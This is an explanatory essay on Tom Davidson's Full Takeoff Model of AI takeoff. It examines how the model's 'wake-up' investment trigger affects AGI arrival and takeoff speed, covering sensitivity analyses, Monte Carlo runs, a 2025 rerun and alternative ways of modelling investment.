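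The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models how early spending affects what happens after AI has automated most cognitive work. It adds up investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency in orders of magnitude, and an explosive phase begins when the total reaches 36. Each of the three has limited room to grow. If developers would have reached maximum spending by the start of that phase anyway, spending earlier does not change the phase's speed, and it gives researchers longer to study capable systems. Under the same condition, the date of the surge stops affecting when AGI arrives.

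If AGI is close, however, extra spending takes the place of better algorithms, so the explosive phase begins with more easy improvements left to find. Developers can also run more AI researchers, because the machine that trained the AI can run copies of it as soon as training ends. In the post's example, using up the room for investment three times faster before the explosive phase raises the maximum speed from 24 to 52 OOMs a year. Without the extra copies, tripling the pace raises the maximum only from 25.5 to 28. The author chose several parameters arbitrarily and says the numbers are illustrative. Most of the increase depends on the assumption that a hundred times as many copies of an AI researcher do ten times as much research.

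A commenter objected that the post treats the room for investment as fixed, when it grows as the world makes more AI chips, so spending early gives it less time to grow. In the FTM, the largest run's share of chips stays constant between 2030 and wake-up, so the surge stays the same size. If the largest run's budget stopped growing instead, growth in world spending on chips would add about 0.09 OOMs a year to the potential surge, or nearly one OOM in ten years.

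### Starting the clock at wake-up

The reviewer of Davidson's report suggested measuring takeoff from wake-up instead of from the 20% mark, mainly to give readers one less concept to remember. Takeoff duration would then depend far more on the trigger. With equal speeds, takeoff would last 12.5 years for a trigger at 1%, 11 years at 6% and 7.5 years at 20%. AGI arrives on the same date in all three cases, so each year's delay in wake-up would shorten takeoff by a year. The new measure would describe how long people have to respond after they recognise what AI can do, whereas Davidson's describes how quickly AI improves.

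The reviewer also criticised Davidson's sensitivity analysis for varying one input while keeping the others at their defaults. An input's effect can depend on those defaults, so the reviewer recommended averaging over the other inputs' possible values and testing inputs in pairs. For example, with equal growth rates, no help from AI and a 1-OOM surge, changing the trigger from 1% to 20% doesn't change AGI's arrival date, but with Davidson's own growth rates the same change delays AGI by more than two years.

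## What published runs of the model show

The simplified calculations suggest that a modest change in the trigger moves AGI by months rather than decades. They leave out most of the feedback in the FTM, so the full simulation is a better test. Epoch AI put the main results on the model's website: an analysis that varies one input at a time, 10,000 runs with random inputs, another 10,000 with a lower compute requirement for AGI, and a comparison of several scenarios.

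### One input at a time

For the parameter-importance analysis, Davidson moved each input from its conservative value to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. He concluded that these seven inputs matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

1. The compute needed to train AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for parallel research, or how much faster progress gets when research effort doubles.
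4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate research on chips and algorithms than to automate the general economy.
6. How severely the tasks that still need people hold back research.
7. How far an AI system can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

The list includes neither the trigger nor the growth rates of investment after wake-up. The compute requirement and the gap determine how far AI has to advance. Items 3 to 6 mostly determine how much progress research produces once AI is doing some of it.

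An input can rank high in this kind of test because the simulation responds strongly to it or because its plausible range is wide. The compute requirement has a very wide range. The best-guess simulation reaches AGI in 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and a gap of 3 OOMs, in 2044 with 10³⁶ FLOP and 4 OOMs, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ FLOP and 6 OOMs. By comparison, doubling or halving the 6% trigger moved AGI by less than a year in the simplified calculation, which leaves out AI's help.

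Davidson's list covers only takeoff speed, and the order could be different for the arrival date. He calls a value aggressive if it makes takeoff faster, but the same value can delay AGI. A small gap makes takeoff faster but delays AGI, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives later and has less time to speed up research. A late wake-up also shortens takeoff and delays AGI in the simplified calculations that use Davidson's rates or include AI's help, and it changes the arrival date by at least as much as the duration. The trigger may therefore matter more for the arrival date in absolute terms, though the compute requirement also changes that date by many years.

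Epoch AI describes the exercise as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". It is good evidence that the wake-up trigger isn't one of the main sources of uncertainty about takeoff speed near the model's best guess, but weaker evidence about scenarios far from that guess.

### Ten thousand random runs

The Monte Carlo analysis varies all the inputs at once. For each run, the program draws most inputs from a log-uniform distribution on either side of the best guess, so ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. For example, a chip-share growth rate between 50% and 60% is as likely as one between 60% and 72%. The program also links the growth rates of investment with each other and with the compute requirement, and it moderately correlates the gap with that requirement.

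Davidson took the distribution for the compute requirement from Cotra's biological anchors report, with small adjustments. He then repeated the analysis with a more aggressive distribution, whose median is about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The table gives both sets of results. The durations cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

| Percentile | Arrival date | Takeoff duration (years) | Arrival date, lower requirement | Takeoff duration, lower requirement (years) |
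|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |

The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, compared with five years in the best-guess simulation. About one year of the difference comes from the rule that discards combinations of parameter values in which AI could already automate too much. It rejects many runs that pair a low compute requirement with a wide gap, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Another year comes from runs in which AI automates research much more easily than the rest of the economy.

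The website's median arrival date is later and its median takeoff is longer. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives them as 2045 and 3.6 years, conditional on AGI before 2100. The condition can't explain the later date, because leaving out runs that don't reach AGI before 2100 makes the median earlier. Chance probably doesn't explain the differences either, because repeating a set of 10,000 runs should shift the median date by only a few months and the median duration by only a few weeks. Davidson and Epoch probably used slightly different versions of the program or its inputs.

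The best-guess simulation has a similar discrepancy. Davidson's summary gives AGI in 2044 and a takeoff of about five years, while people who ran the public version reported 2040 and about three and a half years. Davidson estimates that AGI arrives about five years earlier if AI can think for longer in place of a larger training run. The reviewer of his report found this option switched off, and a later user of the public version had to remove it by hand, so the option probably accounts for most of the difference.

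The random runs also give a rough idea of how much of the acceleration comes from investors. Davidson reports how fast each quantity doubles at various times before AI could automate all cognitive tasks:

| Median doubling time (years) | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
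| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

With a gap of 3.3 OOMs, the largest run takes a little over a year and a half to grow from the 6% trigger to the 20% mark. Adding the median takeoff puts wake-up about four and a half years before AGI. Two years before AGI, about two and a half years after wake-up, faster investment alone would have FLOP per dollar doubling every two years and software efficiency every 2.2 years, but in the simulation both double every 1.2 years. Most of the acceleration by that point therefore comes from AI doing research, as does nearly all of the further acceleration in the final year.

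This comparison mixes medians that may come from different runs, and Davidson thinks world output grows too fast in the FTM because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI. The pattern is clear despite both problems, and it helps explain why his list of seven includes inputs that govern the effect of automation on research but not the trigger.

Davidson's own forecast has a wider range than the Monte Carlo results because AI progress might jump suddenly, and because gathering data, reallocating workers and deploying AI all take time. His median takeoff length is three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. He says which way correcting most of the model's limitations would move the forecast, but he gives no direction for the assumptions about investment before and after wake-up.

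### Inputs that depend on each other

The reviewer's objection to varying one input at a time applies especially to the trigger, because its effect depends on how strongly investors respond. In the simplified calculation, the fastest rates of investor response Davidson considers plausible nearly double the delay that a late wake-up causes. A test that leaves those rates at their defaults will underestimate the trigger's effect if investors respond strongly.

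In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer also asks for the correlation between each input and the results across the Monte Carlo runs. These correlations would combine an input's own effect with the effects of any inputs that tend to vary with it. For example, if runs with fast investment growth after wake-up tend to reach AGI early, this would be partly because of the investment and partly because the program tends to pair fast investment with a low compute requirement. The averaging that the reviewer also recommended would separate the two effects.

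A critic of the model found that changing several inputs together can reverse one of its headline results. Davidson says that, for a given compute requirement, a wider gap means a slower takeoff but an earlier AGI, because useful AI arrives sooner and speeds up research. The critic widened the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, made the remaining human tasks a more severe bottleneck in research, and removed the option of thinking for longer. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later. The critic argues for changing the inputs together because they may share a cause. If firms find it hard to fit AI into their work, this could widen the gap and also make people harder to replace in research.

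In another of the critic's examples, AI might automate the easy tasks quickly and then stall because the harder ones need data that nobody has. Investors would lose interest, and AGI could take much longer even if its compute requirement were modest. No published run includes this case, whatever its inputs, because investment in the FTM can't fall back to its earlier growth rates after wake-up.

The reviewer suggested testing the model against the past by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. This would be a useful check on how the FTM turns research into better chips and algorithms, but it wouldn't test the trigger. That would require data from a period in which the world wakes up, and by Davidson's estimate AI could automate less than 1% of tasks throughout those ten years.

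### When harder tasks bring wake-up forward

The same critic examined how the program spaces tasks along the compute scale. Its rule can bring wake-up forward when AGI becomes harder, even if the 20% mark also becomes harder to reach. Suppose AGI takes 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the gap is 2 OOMs, so that 20% of tasks takes 3 × 10²⁷. If the AGI requirement rises to 10³³ and the gap to 5 OOMs, the 20% mark rises to 10²⁸. But the wider gap also stretches the spacing below 20%, so the requirement for the 6% trigger falls from about 7 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁶. The critic confirmed that the program brings wake-up forward in this case.

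To remove the link, the critic edited the code so that the requirements below 20% are fixed fractions of the requirement at 20%. AI that can do 10% of tasks takes about 14% as much compute as AI that can do 20%, and AI that can do 5% takes about 4% as much. Davidson's best guesses already imply these fractions, so the edit changes the results only when someone changes the gap from its best-guess value.

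The critic then compared the two versions on a scenario about algorithmic progress. AI that can do 20% of tasks still takes 10³² FLOP, but a trick like chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, is enough to turn it into AGI. The gap between 20% AI and AGI therefore shrinks to almost nothing.

| Change from the best guess | Original program | Edited program |
|---|---|---|
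| Wake-up | 3 years later | no change |
| AGI | a little over 1 year sooner | 3.4 years sooner |
| Takeoff duration | just over 9 months | about 0.1 years longer than in the original program |

A three-year delay in wake-up goes with a delay of more than two years in AGI, a much larger effect than the simplified calculation gives for a typical case. Part of the reason is that AGI follows almost immediately after the 20% mark, while investment is still surging. The comparison also overstates the trigger's role, because AI takes over easy tasks much earlier in the edited version. In the original program, AI automates almost nothing until it is close to 10³² FLOP, so it contributes little to research before then.

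The critic also tried spacing the easy tasks as widely as Davidson said he expected, with roughly as much distance between 1% and 20% as between 20% and 100%. AGI then came a little over two years sooner. Here too, the wake-up and help from AI both come earlier, and the published figures don't separate their effects. Even so, the figures suggest that the program's treatment of the least demanding tasks can matter more than whether the trigger is 3%, 6% or 12%.

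### The 2025 rerun

In early 2025, an analyst updated two parts of the public version, using Epoch AI's data on AI trends and a new estimate of what existing systems could do.

| Version | AI could automate all tasks |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Newer growth trends only | late 2034 |
| Revised estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The analyst first changed the inputs to match observed growth. In Epoch AI's data, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improved about threefold, so effective compute grew about twelvefold. The analyst estimated that it grew about 2.5-fold a year under the original settings. The analyst made the chip share grow faster and raised the growth of software research inputs to 2.4-fold a year. With 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, this gives the observed threefold improvement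 (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

The analyst also set the people and equipment in hardware research to grow before wake-up at the rates Davidson used only after it, so wake-up no longer affects that input. Wake-up still increases the computing power that goes to research, but the recalibration removed much of the difference between the periods before and after wake-up that made the trigger matter.

The analyst left the settings for world spending on chips unchanged because the AI boom had not yet led to a meaningful expansion of chip production. In a separate test, raising the growth rate of this spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, on top of economic growth, shortened takeoff by only about four months.

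The analyst also reports that the chip share reaches its 10% ceiling around 2029 under the original settings. Davidson instead describes the share pausing in 2030, with about 1 OOM of growth left that wake-up then releases. In the public version, AI reaches the 20% mark in 2036, which puts wake-up around 2034. If the share is already at its ceiling by then, wake-up sets off no surge in the size of training runs. A late wake-up would still delay AGI by slowing research and chip production, but it would no longer shorten takeoff by moving a surge into it. That may be another reason the trigger is missing from the list of important inputs.

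The second change was more speculative. The analyst guessed that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. The analyst estimated these systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, partly by inferring their size from their prices. With a gap of about 6 OOMs between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost 4 OOMs less than Davidson's best guess.

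This also moves the wake-up trigger. By the program's spacing rule, an AGI requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP and a gap of 4 orders of magnitude put the 6% mark at about 10²⁷ FLOP, the analyst's own figure for late-2024 systems. Under the revised settings, wake-up therefore comes almost at once, even though the analyst thought those systems could do only 2.5% of research tasks. The analyst also found it odd that systems from 2025 automate about 20% of research in the updated program, and blamed the shape of the automation curve. Much of the move from 2040 to 2032 thus comes from placing the present close to wake-up, which depends on a guess about one kind of work.

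### Crunch time and the forecast for 2026

The analyst uses "crunch time" for the period from wake-up to full automation. In the model, it begins when AI could automate 6% of the economy's tasks, which the analyst equates with about 20% of AI research tasks. The analyst expected crunch time to start between 2025 and 2028 and to leave one to five years for governments to act while AI's importance was obvious. The analyst suggests preparations such as drafting legislation and planning how a government AI project might work.

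The analyst built the scenarios in spreadsheets rather than with the simulation, and they leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation. They also assume that growth in training compute slows from fourfold a year to about 2.5-fold by 2030 as data centres become harder to pay for. In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. Most of society wakes up in 2026, and investment in chips, energy and AI companies surges.

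By October 2026, the investment part of the forecast looked roughly right, with capital spending on AI approaching $1 trillion a year. The analyst had used "wake-up" only for trillions of dollars across the whole supply chain and thought the hundreds of billions that companies had announced by early 2025 fell short, so spending in 2026 is near that threshold. A distinct wake-up moment is harder to identify, because the largest technology companies planned to increase capital spending in 2026 only slightly faster than they had over the previous three years.

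The forecast of 20% research automation is much harder to check. Benchmark scores and the share of code that AI writes don't measure automation as the model defines it, because the model weights each task by its value and counts a task only if a company could profitably hand it to AI.

In the aggressive scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. In the conservative scenario, full automation comes in the mid-2030s, and until then each leading developer spends between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars a year on training hardware. That looks low given that Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, even though the bill also covers serving customers.

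METR's 2026 model, which is separate from the FTM and simpler, puts 99% automation of AI research at around 2032, between the central and conservative scenarios. It has no wake-up, and growth in investment slows instead of accelerating. The labour devoted to research doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

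## One switch, a gradual ramp or several triggers

In the Full Takeoff Model, all decision-makers worldwide speed up investment in the same time step, when AI can automate 6% of tasks. Chip designers hire faster, developers start buying a larger share of the world's chips, and laboratories assign more computing power to AI researchers. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* treats wake-up as a single date, when people see AI's economic potential and start to invest more.

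The *Takeoff speeds report* names the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries as the actors who wake up. They control different budgets and have different reasons to care about AI. A company may hope to sell it, while a military may mainly fear that a rival will get it first.

A model with a single wake-up date assumes that all these actors move together and that each goes straight from its old growth rate to its new one. A modeller could instead let growth rates rise gradually as AI improves, with no wake-up date, or give each actor or kind of spending its own trigger.

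### A growth rate that rises with automation

Let x be the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. The FTM's rule for the growth rate of an investment is:

g(x) = g₀ when x is below 6%, and g₁ from 6% upwards

A ramp replaces the jump with a steady rise between two shares, for example 1% and 20%:

g(x) = g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) × p(x)

Here p rises from 0 at the 1% mark to 1 at the 20% mark. It can rise with effective compute, so that each order of magnitude (OOM) adds the same amount to the growth rate, or with the share itself, so that each percentage point adds the same amount.

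For a simplified comparison, apply these rules directly to the speed of the largest training run, with 0.4 OOMs a year before wake-up and 0.7 after it. Suppose the 1% and 20% marks are 2 OOMs apart and the share rises exponentially between them, which puts the 6% trigger 1.2 OOMs above the 1% mark. With a switch, the run reaches the trigger in 3.0 years and the 20% mark 1.1 years later, or 4.1 years in all. With a ramp that follows compute, the time is:

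2 ÷ (0.7 − 0.4) × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 3.7 years

A ramp that follows the share takes 4.2 years, slightly longer than the switch. Because the share rises exponentially, AI can still automate only 4.5% of tasks halfway through the 2 OOMs, so the run has hardly sped up by then. The table also gives results for the spacing in Epoch's program, which puts the two marks 1.9 OOMs apart and the trigger only 0.6 OOMs above the 1% mark.

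| Rule for the run's speed | Years from 1% to 20%, exponential share | Years from 1% to 20%, program's spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout (no wake-up) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Switch at 6% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Ramp that follows compute | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Ramp that follows the share | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 throughout (awake from the start) | 2.9 | 2.7 |

A switch can therefore be faster than gradual recognition. With the program's task spacing, the switch is the fastest of the three responses because it comes early. The shape of the response changes the total by at most half a year, while the spacing of tasks changes the switch's result by about ten months.

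One extra parameter, k, is enough to test how abrupt recognition is:

g(x) = g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) ÷ [1 + (6% ÷ x)^k]

At 6%, growth is halfway between the two rates, and a larger k makes the change steeper. With the exponential share, the 2 OOMs take 3.8 years when k is 1 and 4.0 years when k is 4. As k increases further, the time approaches the switch's 4.1 years.

The ramp matters more after the 20% mark. In the simplified model, the speed above 0.4 comes from growth in the chip share, which can rise by 1 OOM. By the 20% mark, the share has risen by about 0.5 OOMs with a ramp that follows compute and about 0.35 with the switch. Takeoff then lasts 8.8 years with the ramp and 8.4 with the switch, if AI doesn't help with research. AGI arrives 12.5 years after the 1% mark in both cases, because the surge is over by then.

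A ramp also makes growth informative before AI can automate 6% of tasks. With a switch, growth measured at 3% gives no information about the rate after wake-up. With a ramp that follows compute, growth in the largest run would by then have risen from about 2.5-fold a year to 3.2-fold. People might not notice the change, since developers disclose little about their largest runs.

A gradual ramp gives a different answer from a single switch at an unknown date. If the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere on the ramp's 2 OOMs, the average speed at each level of compute is the same as on the ramp. The average time is 3.9 years instead of 3.7, because late triggers add more time than early ones save. The Monte Carlo runs vary the trigger level in this way, so they cover uncertainty about the date but not gradual recognition.

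### A trigger for each kind of spending

The largest run's effective compute is a product of several factors, so their growth rates add. If factor i grows at rate aᵢ until the automated share reaches its own trigger xᵢ, and at bᵢ afterwards, total growth is:

G(x) = the sum over i of [aᵢ if x is below xᵢ, or bᵢ if it is not]

The FTM is the special case in which every xᵢ is 6%. If instead three kinds of spending each add 0.1 OOMs a year when triggered at 2%, 6% and 15% respectively, the run speeds up in steps from 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs a year. It covers the 2 OOMs in about 3.9 years, which is between the times for the ramp that follows compute and the single switch.

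Equal steps describe the FTM poorly, though. With Davidson's rates for the years after 2030, wake-up raises the sum from 71% to 151% a year, and 72 of the 80 added percentage points come from the chip share. Software research adds 6 points and world spending on chips adds 2. Hardware research adds almost nothing at first because of its lag. Splitting the trigger by kind of spending would therefore hardly change the first few years, unless the chip share had a trigger other than 6%.

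The trigger for hardware research has a delayed effect. If chip companies start expanding their research two years after everyone else, FLOP per dollar is about 0.2 OOMs lower eight years after the general wake-up. At 0.4 OOMs a year, that is about half a year of progress.

The 2025 rerun of the FTM was partly staggered, because it effectively set the trigger for people and equipment in hardware research at zero. The Monte Carlo analysis doesn't test staggered triggers, since all kinds of investment speed up on the same date in every run.

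### A trigger for each actor

Several actors can also spend money on the same thing, and then their dollars add, not their growth rates. Total growth is an average of the actors' growth rates, weighted by how much each one spends:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Suppose that companies buy 90% of the world's AI chips and increase their purchases by 50% a year, while governments buy 10% and increase theirs by 10%. Total purchases grow by 46% a year. If governments wake up and their purchases start growing by 100% a year, total growth at first rises to only 55%. Three years later, governments buy about a fifth of the chips, and the total is growing by about 60%. A sudden change by one group of buyers thus looks like a gradual ramp in the data for the whole market.

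This formula assumes that sellers can meet the demand, but the *Takeoff speeds report* argues that after wake-up they can't. In its example, someone who wants to spend $100 billion on AI chips in 2022 has to settle for chips much worse for AI, because NVIDIA, which had a large part of the market, earned only about $10 billion a year from data centres. The same sum would be just as hard to spend well on software researchers, since good people take time to attract and train. Higher offers bring in some extra production and staff, but only up to a point, because few people have the expertise to train newcomers.

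If the supply of chips limits total growth, the first group rich enough to exhaust that supply sets the pace, and those who wake up later mostly bid up prices. This is a good reason to use one date for world spending on chips, but a weaker reason to use one for the chip share, which drives most of the acceleration in the FTM. Developers who wake up together compete for the same chips, so the largest run might get a smaller share than if one developer woke up alone.

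### Reasons to expect a switch

The simplest argument for a single switch is that it needs few inputs. A model with five actors would need a trigger level, two growth rates and a share of spending for each, or about twenty inputs, most of them guesses. More detailed models also have technical problems. Ryan Greenblatt, reviewing Epoch AI's later model GATE, thought it was better than earlier models at showing how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories. But GATE has to calculate the best investment plan, and Epoch AI warns that this calculation can go wrong for some settings. It advises users to check whether surprising results persist when they change the inputs slightly. The FTM doesn't optimise anything, so it can't fail in this way.

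There are also economic reasons for investment to jump. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck are the economists best known for the argument that uncertainty makes firms put off investments they can't undo. Take a chip factory that costs $20 billion. It will be worth $33 billion if demand for AI takes off and $11 billion if it doesn't, the two are equally likely, and the company will know which in a year. Building now gives an expected gain of $2 billion. Waiting gives an even chance of a $13 billion gain, which is worth about $5.9 billion today at a 10% discount rate, so the company waits. If the two outcomes stay 50% above and below the average, it builds at once only when the factory's expected value is above about $34 billion, some 70% more than the cost. (The calculation leaves out the sales lost by waiting, which would lower this threshold.)

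A company in this position spends nothing for years and then commits $20 billion. A whole industry would do so on one date only if the companies had similar thresholds or if one piece of news, such as an impressive demonstration, settled the question for all of them. Otherwise, companies with cheaper projects, or projects they can more easily abandon, would move earlier, and total investment would rise gradually.

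Imitation can pull different thresholds together. The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced models in which each person joins in once enough others have. Applied to AI, suppose that investors' own thresholds are spread evenly from 2% to 20% of tasks, and that seeing everyone else invest would lower an investor's threshold by k percentage points. The fraction F of investors who have moved, at automated share x, is then:

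F = (x − 2) ÷ (18 − k), with x and k in percentage points

With no imitation (k = 0), investors join one at a time until AI can automate 20% of tasks. With k = 12, all of them have joined by the time it can automate 8%. With k = 18 or more, the first investor to join brings in all the others, so the gradual ramp becomes a single switch. This happens at 2%, the threshold of the most eager investor, although the average investor acting alone would have waited until 11%.

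Cascades like this are a poor basis for a fixed trigger level. In a small version of Granovetter's best-known example, each of ten funds invests once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from zero to nine. The fund with threshold zero invests, which persuades the fund with threshold one, and so on until all ten have invested. If the second fund's threshold is two instead of one, only the first fund invests. The two groups are almost identical, and no estimate of the average threshold could distinguish them.

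Markets for new consumer products also show abrupt takeoffs. *Will It Ever Fly?*, a study of sales of new household durables, defines the takeoff as the first year in which percentage growth in sales crosses a threshold, which is lower when sales are already large. The rule identified the takeoff correctly in over 90% of product categories. Buying a new appliance is a much smaller commitment than building a data centre, so the study supports the idea of a threshold more than any particular level for AI investment.

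### Who moved first

AI investment so far looks more like a sequence than a single switch. The table gives a dated sign of each group's behaviour.

| Actor | Dated sign | What it mainly affects in the FTM |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Compute in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, 2012–18 | Chip share, software research |
| US government | Subsidies for chip factories and limits on chip exports to China, August and October 2022 | World spending on chips |
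| Large technology companies | Capital spending grew about 70% a year after March 2023 | World spending on chips |
| Chip manufacturers | No large expansion of production by early 2025 | World spending on chips, hardware research |
| Lenders and shareholders | Technology companies' capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 | How long spending can keep growing |
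| Ordinary firms | 22% of US firms used AI in July 2026, on the Census Bureau's measure | Revenue, which the FTM leaves out |

The technology companies' growth looks more like a takeoff than the developers' does under the rule in *Will It Ever Fly?*, because the technology companies were already spending heavily when their growth sped up, while the developers' early runs grew very fast but cost little. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks, so the technology companies responded when AI was still far below the 6% trigger on his scale.

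Apart from the government, the order in which the groups moved broadly fits the argument about irreversible investment, because those who would lose most from a mistake moved last. A developer can stop renting chips within months, but a large data centre takes about two years to build and a chip factory takes two to five. The order also fits a cascade, in which each group responded to the one before it. But a cascade that had already lasted more than three years by October 2026 is slow compared with the model. In the simplified calculation, AI goes from automating 1% of tasks to 20% in about four years, so a cascade this slow would look like a ramp.

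Ordinary firms are hard to fit to a trigger based on what AI can do at work. They employ most of the people whose tasks the 6% refers to, and they can see directly whether a system does a job well enough. Yet suppliers invested hundreds of billions of dollars before most firms used AI. The Census figure is also a weak measure of automation, because a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work. So far, investors seem to have responded to what they expect AI to do, and the FTM has no variable for expectations.

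The lenders and shareholders come closest to the outside investors that Davidson describes. As long as technology companies could pay for data centres from their own earnings, a few executives could decide to build them without convincing anyone else. Once spending exceeds cash flow, further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, who have not yet had to make that decision. A model with separate triggers could have one for company executives and a later one for outside investors. If the second never fired, spending would grow only as fast as the companies' earnings.

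The US government moved before the technology companies. In 2022 it passed a law to subsidise domestic chip factories, then restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The *Takeoff speeds report* accepts that governments, chip manufacturers and investors already knew that AI was strategically important, but argues that they still acted as if it could change the world far less than it actually could. On that view, the 2022 measures came from awareness of AI and don't count as wake-up. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes wake-up hard to date, because someone has to judge how large a response must be to count.

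### Whether governments need their own trigger

Davidson's wake-up is supposed to include AI's strategic value, but the trigger counts only paid work. Suppose a million people around the world find and fix security flaws in software and earn $100,000 a year each. Their combined pay would be $100 billion, so their work would count as 0.2% of tasks. AI that could do all of it would bring the world hardly any closer to the 6% trigger, but a government that learned a rival had such a system would probably act before the trigger was reached.

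The *Takeoff speeds report* makes a similar point about how fast AI affects different parts of life. In one example, AI massively increases military power overnight without speeding up technological progress, so takeoff is fast in one strategic sense and slow in another. Davidson also lists developments whose timing his framework can't predict, such as AI that is better than people at persuasion and deception. A government might respond to any of these, and the share of automated tasks is at best loosely related to them.

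A modeller could treat a security event as random. *Will It Ever Fly?* uses a hazard model for product takeoffs, which estimates the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. With a constant hazard h, the probability of a security event within t years is:

1 − e^(−ht)

In the example with the exponential share, the largest run takes 3.0 years to grow from the 1% mark to the 6% trigger. If the hazard rate for an event that wakes up governments is 10% a year, the probability that they wake up before the economic trigger is 26%. At 20% a year, it is 45%. The hazard rate would probably rise as AI became more capable. Nobody has good data for either the hazard rate or the 6% trigger.

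A government trigger would also fit the historical evidence better, since governments paid for most of the spending surges on which Davidson based his growth rates. If companies wake up first and governments years later, those precedents apply to the government wake-up, and the growth rates for the years in between have to be based on how companies spend their own and their investors' money.

Governments might also respond by slowing AI down. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes clear evidence that AI will be transformative, which would attract investment, from clear evidence that it is dangerous (a "warning shot"), which could lead to restrictions. The analyst behind the 2025 rerun expected a surge of investment and tighter regulation in the same year. Davidson's personal forecast does not account for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, such as delaying deployment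 by more than six months. He notes that competition could limit such delays in strategically important fields.

The single switch can represent only the first response, because wake-up always makes investment grow faster. With separate triggers, growth can slow after the government's trigger. For example, if restrictions cut the largest run's growth from 0.4 to 0.3 OOMs a year, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs without AI's help would take about 13 years instead of 10.

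## Models that do without a trigger

The FTM needs a trigger because it doesn't calculate what investors stand to gain. Davidson has called this a significant weakness, and his "hacky" growth rates stand in for the missing calculation. They leave out, for example, the possibility that AI companies capture too little of the value they create. He suggests that such companies might be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors and governments have woken up.

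In the FTM, if the largest run costs $4 billion at wake-up, the largest run three months later costs more than $5 billion. If spending then stayed at $5 billion, the largest run would grow only as fast as chips and algorithms improved. At Davidson's rates, that would be about 0.29 OOMs a year three years after wake-up, instead of 0.70.

Some modellers avoid the trigger by writing down a spending path in advance. Others calculate how much it would pay to spend.

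### Spending paths fixed in advance

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report has no wake-up. The cost of the largest training run grows quickly until it reaches about $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, and then rises 3% a year with the economy, whatever AI does along the way.

Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043 and Cotra's is 2053, even though he took his distribution of compute requirements from her. He attributes the difference to his higher maximum cost for the largest training run, to AI speeding up research, and to the fact that AI systems can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. He estimates that his faster growth in spending brings AGI forward by only about two years.

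A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the largest run costs $4 billion in 2030 on both paths. On the fixed path, the cost grows at Cotra's early rate of 28% a year compounded continuously (about 32% over a calendar year), reaching about $38 billion in 2038 and $200 billion in 2044. If wake-up comes in 2034 in the FTM, the largest run costs about $9 billion that year and about $210 billion by 2038. From 2038 to 2045, the FTM's run costs four to six times as much as the fixed path's, a lead of 0.6 to 0.8 OOMs. At 0.4 OOMs a year, that is one and a half to two years of progress.

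Forecasters still use fixed paths. In METR's 2026 model, research labour doubles every year until 2029 and by 2032 is about 11 times its 2026 level, compared with 64 times if the doubling had continued. The spreadsheet scenarios from the 2025 rerun of the FTM also use fixed paths. With a steady slowdown, training compute in these scenarios grows about 300-fold over the five years to 2030 instead of 1,000-fold.

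Both of these paths slow down at about the time when Davidson expected spending to pause until wake-up. In the FTM, spending picks up again if AI becomes capable enough, but in METR's model even extremely capable AI in 2029 would not delay the slowdown.

A fixed path is easiest to defend over a few years. Chip factories and large data centres take years to build, so people who recognise AI's potential today can do little to change the number of chips available next year. Davidson's FTM also has the largest training run follow a fixed path until 2030, unless wake-up comes early, and his forecast of that run's cost has held up well so far.

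Over longer periods, the modeller has to guess when the growth will end. Cotra's early rate, about 1.3-fold a year, is far below the twofold to 3.5-fold annual growth that analysts have since measured in the cost of the largest training run. A modeller can use a newer rate, but the path doesn't include the cause of the faster growth, so it can't help anyone judge whether that growth will last.

### A planner who weighs the returns

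Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment as the result of a decision instead of assuming its path. This is what "endogenous" means in the model's full name, Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. When Davidson acknowledged the weakness in his own model, he mentioned that Epoch was working on one of this kind.

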